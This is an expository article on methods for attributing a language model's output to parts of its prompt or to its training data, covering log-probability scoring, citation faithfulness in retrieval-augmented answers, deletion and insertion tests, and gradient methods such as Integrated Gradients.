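# Attributing a Language Model's Output to Its Prompt and Its Training Data

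## What it means to attribute one output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question with some documents attached, it produces an answer. Attribution means trying to find out where one such answer came from. An attribution method scores each part of the prompt, or each example in the model's training data, by how much it contributed to that answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes people who want such scores, including a developer who has to know whether the source document led to an invented fact in a summary, and a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that set off a harmful reply. Scores for training examples have other uses, such as paying authors whose work shaped an answer, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen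 and colleagues, 2023) discusses.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given five tokens should put the highest probability on "Berlin", a much smaller one on "Bonn" and an even smaller one on "Paris". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The resulting text is called a generation.

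Probabilities usually appear as natural logarithms. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the smaller the probability, the more negative its logarithm. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model labeling a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" gets a log-probability of −0.0214 (a probability of about 98%), and "Positive" gets −4.82 (about 0.8%).

Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole generation is a product: the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, a standard step that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also sets out. For a prompt $x$ and a generation of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

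$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the prompt is "The office moved to Berlin in May. The office has forty staff. Where is the office?" and the generation is "In Berlin.", which is three tokens if the full stop counts as one. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sums look like this:

| Token | Probability, full prompt | Log-probability | Probability, first sentence removed | Log-probability |
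|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Berlin | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | −1.02 | 0.009 | −4.71 |

Removing the first sentence lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3.69, and the entire drop occurs at "Berlin". Removing the sentence about the staff would barely change the total. This is the simplest form of prompt attribution. The number being explained, here the log-probability of the answer, is called the target score, and the part of the generation it belongs to is called the target span. Choosing "Berlin" alone as the target span would have given the same result in this example, but the choice needs care because it often changes the result.

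The second pair of columns scores the original answer, "In Berlin.", under the shortened prompt, not whatever the model would have written instead. This takes little compute because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, a single pass through the model yields the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an already complete text. *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of the documentation for Captum, an open-source library for explaining models, warns that one-pass scoring can give slightly different numbers from token-by-token generation. Captum uses the log-probability as its default target.

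Logarithms are even more useful for long answers. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, although nothing in it is surprising. Its log-probability is −31.6, which is easier to work with.

### Two kinds of source, two counterfactuals

A source is anything that can receive credit for the target span, either a part of the prompt or a training example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists prompt sources of many sizes: parts of tokens, tokens, spans, sentences, documents, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and retrieved passages. The analyst has to choose which of these to use. A training example is one of the texts from which the model learned its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input.

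To attribute an answer to a source, we ask how probable the same answer would have been without that source. For a sentence in the prompt, we remove the sentence and keep the model the same. For a training example, we keep the prompt the same and use a model trained without that example. The resulting change in the target score, when only one source is removed, is that source's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it takes one more pass through the model for a sentence, but a new training run for a training example. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies the computation this requires as the main limitation of the approach. Much of the work on training data consists of ways to estimate the effect without a new training run for each example.

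An answer can depend on both the prompt and the training data. "Berlin" may depend on a sentence in the prompt and also on the thousands of training texts from which the model learned to interpret such a sentence, so a high score for the sentence does not make those texts less important. Worked examples in a prompt look like training examples, but they count as parts of the prompt because they do not change the model's weights.

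Leave-one-out effects are known to understate the influence of redundant sources. If two sentences both place the office in Berlin, removing either one changes little, so both score near zero even though the answer depends on the pair. Duplicates in the training data cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, the Shapley value, which averages a source's effect over the different sets of other sources it could be added to. This is fairer but takes much more computation.

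"Contributed" can also mean that a source changed the score or that it changed the content of the answer. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". If the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain training text, removing that text may sharply lower the probability of the original wording. The text then contributed according to a measure based on the score, but not according to one based on meaning, because both answers make the same claim. Almost all existing methods use the score, so a large effect may reflect only a change in phrasing.

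The literature uses "instance" in two senses. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an instance-wise explanation explains one prediction rather than the whole model. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), instance attribution means scoring training examples rather than parts of the input. Highlighting the words in a prompt that led to one answer is therefore instance-wise but is not instance attribution, while scoring training examples for one answer is both.

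### How the methods arrive at scores

Most methods use either ablation or gradients. Ablation means removing or masking a source and measuring the target score again, as in the table above. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when some of the numbers used to compute it change slightly. Those numbers are the model's internal representations of each token in prompt attribution, and its weights in training data attribution. A gradient gives only the slope at the current values, so it can misestimate the effect that ablation measures if the score does not change at a constant rate as a sentence is removed.

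Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods into three families and find the same three for prompts and for training data. Perturbation methods remove or alter sources and measure how the score changes, which for training data means retraining the model. Gradient methods compute slopes and are fast, since they need only one or a few passes forward and backward through the model, while perturbing each of $d$ input features separately takes at least $d$ runs. The best-known gradient methods for training data are influence functions, which estimate how the model would differ without a given example. Methods in the third family remove many random subsets of sources, record the score each time and fit a weighted sum to the results, using each source's weight as its attribution. Zhang and colleagues note that this can also be seen as a form of perturbation, so the families are not sharply separated.

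### Support, self-report and circuits

People often take a citation for an attribution. Many systems retrieve passages, place them in the prompt and have the model mark each sentence of its answer with the passage that backs it. Worledge and colleagues separate two relations that such a mark can stand for. A source corroborates a statement if the statement follows from it. A source contributes to a statement if the model would have behaved differently without it. Corroboration has nothing to do with the model: had another model, or a person, written the same sentence, the same documents would support it. Contribution is always a fact about one particular model. (Worledge and colleagues reserve the word for training examples, but the distinction carries over to prompts without difficulty.)

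Contribution and support do not imply each other. An instruction to answer in one word contributes heavily to the answer but supports nothing in it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that answers a question about the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct, but the document may not have contributed to the answer.

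Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often planted words change which passage a model cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five retrieved passages per question and had it end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. Citations moved this way for 9% to 15% of the claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. When they removed the planted words,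 the rate was zero.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, which goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. The experiment shows that shared wording alone can move a citation away from the passage that supports the claim. Finding out whether a cited passage mattered to an unaltered answer still requires removing the passage and scoring the answer again.

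People can confuse attribution with a model's own account of its sources, including the citations it writes. If someone asks a model "Which document did you use?", the answer is another output, which also depends on a prompt and training data. The answer may be accurate, but it needs to be checked with attribution methods and can't replace their results.

The study of a model's internal circuits, which Zhang and colleagues call component attribution, is more closely related. Researchers disturb neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) or whole subnetworks and measure the effect on the output. The techniques are much the same as those for prompt and training-data attribution, but they credit parts of the model instead of text. A circuit analysis might establish which attention heads carried "Berlin" from the prompt into the answer, but it would not by itself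 establish which of two sentences supplied the word, or which training texts gave those heads their function.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Remove part of the prompt, generate again, compare the answers | The model's text output |
| Remove part of the prompt, score the original answer again | Log-probabilities for a text the analyst supplies |
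| Compute gradients for prompt tokens | The weights |
| Search the training set for text similar to the answer | The training data |
| Estimate the effect of training examples from gradients | The weights and the training data |
| Train again without an example | The training data, the training procedure and the computing power to repeat it |

Everything in the table is possible in principle with an open model whose developer has also published the training data. Very little of it is possible with a closed commercial model, and the trend is towards less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to request them only with the model's reasoning switched off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's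 *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run Claude models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the reply empty. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in 2025. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the answer was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

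Even an interface that returns log-probabilities may not return the ones needed to re-score an old answer under a new prompt. The Gemini feature that Dong describes gives them for the tokens the model has just chosen and for up to 20 alternatives at each step, but the model might no longer choose the tokens of the old answer. If that answer is a one-word label, the list of alternatives will often include it. If it is a paragraph, the new generation soon diverges from it, and the returned log-probabilities can no longer be used to score it.

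The remaining method is repetition, which is crude but measures contribution, unlike reading the model's citations. An outsider can run the full prompt a hundred times and the shortened prompt a hundred times, and count how often the same claim appears. If the share falls from 80% to 2%, the missing sentence clearly mattered. A fall from 80% to 75% is within the noise of a hundred runs. The outsider can't turn off the randomness, because GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls it, and recent Claude models reject any value below 1.

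Training data attribution has no such fallback. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *dattri-LLM* that most methods able to handle large models rely on a gradient for each training example, and computing these gradients requires both the weights and the examples. Only the developer of a closed model has both. An outsider can find a public web page that matches an answer word for word, but this only shows a resemblance and perhaps raises a suspicion that the page was in the training set. An outsider can also run the same prompt through an open model and attribute that model's answer, but the scores would describe only the open model.

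## Stating the question and the test that fits it

An attribution method can give quite different scores for the same answer, depending on choices the analyst makes beforehand, sometimes without noticing. Nguyen lists five such choices: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generated it, and the sources that can receive credit. Nguyen calls a complete set of these choices an Attribution Contract and illustrates it with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir".

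### The five choices

Suppose we want to explain why a model produced "noir" while translating an English sentence into French. Its input at that point included both the prompt and the start of its own translation, "Le chien est". If all these tokens can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes a French adjective likely. Someone checking the translation probably wants to know which English word led to "noir". To answer that, we should hold "Le chien est" fixed and assign credit only to the prompt. Most of the credit then goes to "black".

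| What we want to know | Target span | Stays fixed | Eligible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict this word? | noir | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which part of the prompt led to this word? | noir | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Which part of the prompt led to the translation? | Le chien est noir | The whole translation | The prompt |

The model still reads the fixed tokens, but the method doesn't vary them. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a neutral reference input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Fixed tokens keep their real values at every step. But as Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaTrace*, even when the answer's tokens are fixed, the model's internal representations of them can still change when it reads a different prompt.

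The score also needs specifying, even for a single token. A model first computes a raw number for each token in its vocabulary, the logit, and then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities. The log-probability of token $y$ is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a word in the prompt raises every logit by the same amount, it raises the logit of "noir" but leaves its probability unchanged. The word would get credit under one score and none under the other.

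The generation process matters because some models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a blank or scrambled text and refines all of it over many steps. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we could ask which words of the prompt mattered, or at which step the answer became fixed. For the second question, the steps are the sources, so we test the scores by disturbing a step instead of a word.

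Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on 120 questions from a public question-answering set, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many blocks of weights. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of it (counting positive and negative scores alike), the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the formatting tokens that surround chat messages, much of it to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which carries no content.

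When Nguyen fixed the generated tokens and left only the prompt eligible, the order of the prompt tokens changed as well. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On average, just over half of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. Changing only the score had a similar effect:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
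|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, since a token's log-probability rises exactly when its probability does. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two gradients rank the input tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, and the multiplier differs from point to point, so the two totals can rank the tokens differently. Removing one source at a time avoids this problem because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most.

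The percentages come from one gradient method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they would probably differ for a long report. Integrated Gradients is also unreliable on mixture-of-experts models, where its attribution scores often don't add up to the change in the target score. Still, the correlations are low enough that a list of important tokens means little without the target score and the list of eligible sources.

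### Credit for the model's own words

A developer finds an invented fact in a model's summary and computes attribution scores for it over all the preceding tokens, including the summary's own. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the invented fact and very little to the source document, so the developer concludes that the document didn't cause the error. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores describe how the model predicted one token from everything before it, and the immediately preceding words usually help with that, whatever the document contains.

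To find out whether the document led to the invented fact, the developer has to compute new scores for the document alone, holding the summary so far fixed. If one ambiguous sentence stands out, the developer can rewrite it, whereas the original scores would have suggested changing how the model generates text.

The new scores can still miss part of the prompt's influence on "noir". The model wrote "Le chien est" because the prompt mentions a dog, and those words in turn influence "noir". The scores for "noir" are computed with those words fixed, so they measure only what the prompt adds beyond them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticize common methods because they set the scores of generated tokens to zero and add up the rest, which discards this indirect influence. The loss is small for a one-word answer, but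 it can be large when a model reasons at length before answering.

### Choosing the target

Suppose a model answers, "The office is in Berlin, the German capital." A sentence in the prompt that places the office in Berlin should get a high score if the target span is "Berlin". It may get almost none if the target span is "German", because the model can infer "German" from "Berlin", which is already fixed. A target span chosen to explain a claim should include the words that first commit the model to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also holds the earlier words fixed, defining the score of a selected statement as its probability given the context, the question and the answer up to that point.

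Even a well-chosen word may have too many causes for one set of scores. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2, an early language model, the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually give most credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model preferred one token, the target $t$, to another, the foil $f$. The contrastive score of a source $i$ is

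$$\big[\log p(t \mid x) - \log p(f \mid x)\big] - \big[\log p(t \mid x_{\setminus i}) - \log p(f \mid x_{\setminus i})\big],$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that source. If removing "from" lowers the log-probabilities of "barking" and "crying" by 3 each, its score is zero. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. The gradient version takes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores.

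Using a foil also makes the choice between logits and log-probabilities irrelevant. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the term $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$ is the same for both tokens and cancels.

The evidence that contrastive scores help people is positive but modest. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When the model was wrong, they did little better than chance (52.3% with contrastive scores). In tests where grammatical rules identify the word that should matter, contrastive scores agreed with the rules better than ordinary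 scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. This agreement is weaker evidence than a test that changes the prompt, because a model may follow the rules of grammar for reasons a linguist would not expect.

A good foil is often hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard tests and looked for the first wrong token in each. They accepted a foil only if substituting it led to a correct continuation and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. They found a foil that met both conditions in 17% of failures on tasks for AI agents, about 20% on coding and on following instructions, and 41% on mathematics. Looser criteria would have admitted more cases, but many errors do not result from a single wrong token.

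Where a foil existed, the scores often helped. In one case the instructions forbade commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in a larger one. Errors in mathematics were harder to explain. One model worked out that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt explains that error, which probably arose in the calculation itself.

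### The size of a source

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as sources, which are long enough to make a statement and short enough to check. Single words can be more precise, but there are many more of them to test, and removing one may leave a broken sentence such as "The office moved to in May."

Scores also transfer less well between models when the sources are smaller. Chlenski and colleagues removed parts of prompts that asked yes-or-no questions about a passage, and compared the effects across eleven models. For a typical pair of models, the effects in one accounted for 45% of the variation in the other when the parts were sentences, but only 17% when they were single words. For the answers themselves, the figure was 72% in both cases. Someone who studies an open model as a stand-in for a closed one therefore has better reason to trust its sentence scores than its word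 scores, although this does not make word scores wrong for any one model.

The scores of a sentence's words do not necessarily add up to the sentence's score. Some methods ensure that scores add up to the effect of removing everything, but leave-one-out scores may not, because they understate the effect of redundant words.

### Scoring the original answer again

Nguyen's rule for testing attributions is to change only the eligible sources, keep fixed what the explanation kept fixed, and measure the same score. For scores that concern the prompt, this means removing parts of the prompt and rescoring the original answer, instead of having the model write a new one.

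A new answer generated after removing a sentence would be hard to compare with the original. The model might write "Berlin." instead of "In Berlin.", or it might write "I don't know." Someone has to judge that only the second change drops the claim. Random sampling can also change the wording when the removed sentence had no effect. Scoring the original answer compares the same tokens each time and detects drops in probability too small to change what the model writes.

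When a model gives a harmful reply, the developer may want to know what it would have written without a suspicious passage. Only regenerating the reply can show that. Attributing the original answer is a different task, and its scores may predict the regenerated reply poorly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The standard tests remove sources and check whether the scores predicted the effect of removing them. In this example, a prompt contains four sentences and the question "Where is the office?", and a model answers "In Berlin." Method X, Method Y and all the numbers are invented. The last column gives the leave-one-out effects.

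| Sentence | Short name | Method X | Method Y | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office moved to Berlin in May. | Move | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The Berlin lease runs until 2031. | Lease | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The office has forty staff. | Staff | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A Paris branch may follow. | Paris | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

For a deletion curve, we remove the sentences one after another, starting with the highest score, and score "In Berlin." each time. We then rescale the log-probabilities so that the full prompt gives 1 and the prompt without any of the four sentences gives 0. Here that means adding 5 and dividing by 4. In Method X's order, the results are:

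| Removed so far | Log-probability of "In Berlin." | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Move | −2.6 | 0.60 |
| Move, Lease | −5.4 | 0 (from −0.10) |
| Move, Lease, Staff | −5.4 | 0 (from −0.10) |
| All four | −5.0 | 0 |

With only the Paris sentence left, "In Berlin." is less likely than with no sentences at all, so two of the rescaled values fall below zero. Liang and colleagues cut such values off at 0 and 1 and do not let the curve rise again once it has fallen. The area under the curve, joining the points with straight lines, is

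$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + 0.60 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0\right) = 0.275.$$

A smaller area is better, because removing important sentences early makes the curve fall early. Method Y puts the staff sentence first, although removing it changes nothing, and has an area of 0.525. The average over all 24 orders is 0.58, so Method Y is only slightly better than chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends comparing a method with random orders in this way. In Nguyen's experiment on next-token predictions, the scores beat random orders for 91% of the target tokens.

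An insertion curve starts without the four sentences and adds them in order of score, so a larger area is better. Method X's area is 0.83. Adding the move sentence alone brings the curve to 0.83 of its full height, but removing it from the full prompt lowered the curve by only 0.40, because the lease sentence also points to Berlin and partly makes up for the missing move sentence. Nguyen's scores did less well on insertion, where they beat random orders for 78% of the target tokens, than on deletion.

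Many papers call the area under either curve RISE. The name comes from *RISE* (2018), which presented a method for explaining image classifiers and proposed testing it by deleting and inserting pixels. As *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes, the area depends only on the order of the scores. If Method X had given the move sentence 8.0 instead of 2.0, its area would be the same.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, also takes the sizes of the scores into account. In the version that Liang and colleagues use, we set negative scores to zero and compute the remaining sources' share of the total score. We add the gap between this share and the deletion curve to the curve, cap values at 1, rescale the result to run from 1 to 0 if necessary, and take the area again. After Method X's first removal, the remaining share is 0.50 and the curve is at 0.60, so the gap of 0.10 raises the curve to 0.70. The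 next point rises from 0 to 0.125. Lower MAS is better for deletion, and Method X's is 0.33. It would be 0.39 if the move sentence's score were 8.0, because the lease sentence would then get far too little credit.

In practice, the sources may be thousands of individual tokens. Liang and colleagues remove them in 20 steps, replacing each with an end-of-sequence token so that the other tokens keep their positions. Walker and Ewetz use the same replacement but work sentence by sentence, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text. The replacement affects both curves, and Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that removing words outright can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Areas from papers that use different replacements or step counts are therefore not comparable.

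### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two other tests. The first is the top-$k$ log-probability drop, which is how much the answer's log-probability falls after removing the $k$ sources with the highest scores. A larger drop is better. For $k = 1$, Method X removes the move sentence and gets a drop of 1.6, while Method Y removes the staff sentence and gets 0. For $k = 2$, the drops are 4.4 for Method X and 1.6 for Method Y. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$, because leave-one-out measures this drop for every source. At larger $k$, another method can do better, because leave-one-out may rank two redundant sources near the bottom.

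The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. We draw random subsets of sources, remove everything else and score the original answer each time. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the sources it contains. LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured results. Using probabilities or log-probabilities makes no difference, since both give the same ranks. Here are six subsets of the four sentences:

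| Sentences kept | Measured log-probability | Sum for Method X | Sum for Method Y | Sum for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move, Lease, Staff | −0.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Move, Staff | −1.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Move, Paris | −1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Lease, Staff | −2.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Lease, Paris | −2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Staff, Paris | −5.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

Method X puts the third and fourth subsets in the wrong order and gets the rest right. With $n$ subsets and $d$ the difference between a subset's predicted and measured ranks, the correlation is

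$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{6 \cdot 35} = 0.94.$$

Method Y scores 0.71, mainly because it assigns so much credit to the staff sentence. Six subsets are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test needs more, or the result will depend heavily on which subsets were picked. When the sources are training examples, each subset requires another training run.

Leave-one-out gets a perfect 1.00 here, but it underestimates the combined effect of the move and lease sentences. Their scores add up to 2.5, while removing both lowers the log-probability by 4.4. LDS doesn't detect this because it compares only ranks. It can also miss a source whose content the model already learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that LDS and the top-$k$ drop both measure the effect of removal,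 which may be close to zero for such a source even if it fully supports the answer.

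## Gradient, attention and propagation methods for prompt tokens

Measuring the effect of each token in a 2,000-token prompt by removing the tokens one at a time takes 2,000 passes through the model. Gradients, activations and attention weights can be used to estimate these effects for all the tokens at once with less computation, though some of the estimates are poor.

### Gradient norm and input times gradient

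Each prompt token enters the model as an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ the target score, such as the log-probability of "Berlin". One forward pass computes $F$, and one backward pass computes its gradient $g_i = \partial F / \partial e_i$ for every token. Since $g_i$ is itself a long list, we have to reduce it to a single score. Two common choices are

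$$\text{gradient norm} = \lVert g_i \rVert, \qquad \text{input times gradient} = e_i \cdot g_i.$$

The gradient norm, or saliency, measures how fast the score changes when a token's embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Input times gradient can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the score kept changing at its present rate.

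The gradient norm and input times gradient can give very different results for the same token. If a token's embedding is $(2, -1)$ and its gradient is $(0.5, 1)$, the gradient norm is 1.12, but input times gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. Small changes to the embedding can change the score, but moving it toward zero has no first-order effect.

The gradient of a target token's log-probability also contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. It is the same for every prompt token, so it doesn't affect their ranking for a single target token. But in a total over a longer target span, the tokens the model was least sure of tend to dominate, even if they are filler words.

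### Integrated gradients

Gradients can miss an influence entirely if the score has stopped changing by the time the input reaches its real value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At the reference input $x = 0$ its value is 0, and at the real input $x = 2$ its value is 1. The input clearly made a difference, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so both of the scores above are 0 as well.

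Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. If the function is smooth enough, the attributions always add up to the difference between the real and the reference score, a property called completeness.

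For the same function, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients score redundant sources differently. Suppose $x = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ stand for two sentences that both place the office in Berlin. Removing either one leaves $f$ at 1, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. Integrated Gradients gives each sentence 0.5.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

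### The reference input and the number of steps

The reference input defines what it means for a source to be absent. With a reference of 1 instead of 0, the attribution in the example above would be 0, because $f$ has already reached its maximum there. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and gives a score near zero, assuming the score is a probability. If the score is a log-probability, the reference should make the answer unlikely, because a log-probability near zero would mean that the model was almost certain of the answer.

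For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends all-zero embeddings as the reference input for integrated gradients. No real text has such embeddings, but training tends to give unimportant words small ones, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for a word that doesn't matter. The paper's translation example keeps the start and end markers and sets all other embeddings to zero. A mask or end-of-sequence token can also serve as the reference, but the scores will differ.

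Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced steps, each of which takes a forward and backward pass. Five steps give 0.8 in the example, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the actual change in the score, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum with the actual change and add steps if the two disagree.

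The extra computation doesn't always improve the rankings. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) set the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of prompt tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For Llama-3.2 3B on a word-prediction test, their summary measure of the drop was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients with 20 points, 1.12 for input times gradient and 0.23 for random tokens. But for Gemma-3 4B on translation, Integrated Gradients did best of the methods they tried.

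Their own methods generalize the gradient norm. Let $y$ be the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. The score of a prompt token is

$$\left\lVert v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert,$$

where $v$ is a direction that the analyst chooses. If $v$ holds the output weights for "Berlin", this is the gradient norm of that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift changes the whole predicted distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which affects how sharply the probabilities peak. Each requires one backward pass.

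Liu and colleagues tested six small models on two datasets. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the better of these two Scopes significantly outperformed the best older gradient method, though sometimes by a small margin (1.32 against 1.28 for Llama-3.2 1B on word prediction). This is surprising because neither Scope uses the target token. They seem to find the tokens that matter to the prediction in general. They therefore can't explain why the model preferred "Berlin" to "Paris", which requires a contrastive score.

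### Completeness in mixture-of-experts models

Integrated Gradients assumes that the score changes smoothly along the line. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token. As the embeddings move from the reference to their real values, the router may switch experts, and the score can jump. Suppose it jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along and is flat on either side. Every gradient the method computes is then 0, so the attributions add up to 0 instead of 1, however many steps we use.

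Nguyen measured this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. The residual is the part of the change in score that the attributions fail to account for, as a percentage of that change:

| Steps | Median residual, routing recomputed at each step | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Frozen routing means the model uses the experts chosen for the real prompt at every point on the line. Freezing the routing lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. The remaining residual of 17% is far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the same code gave exact results on a linear model. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in smaller trials.

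Freezing also changes the question. The scores then leave out any influence a prompt token had by changing which experts the model used.

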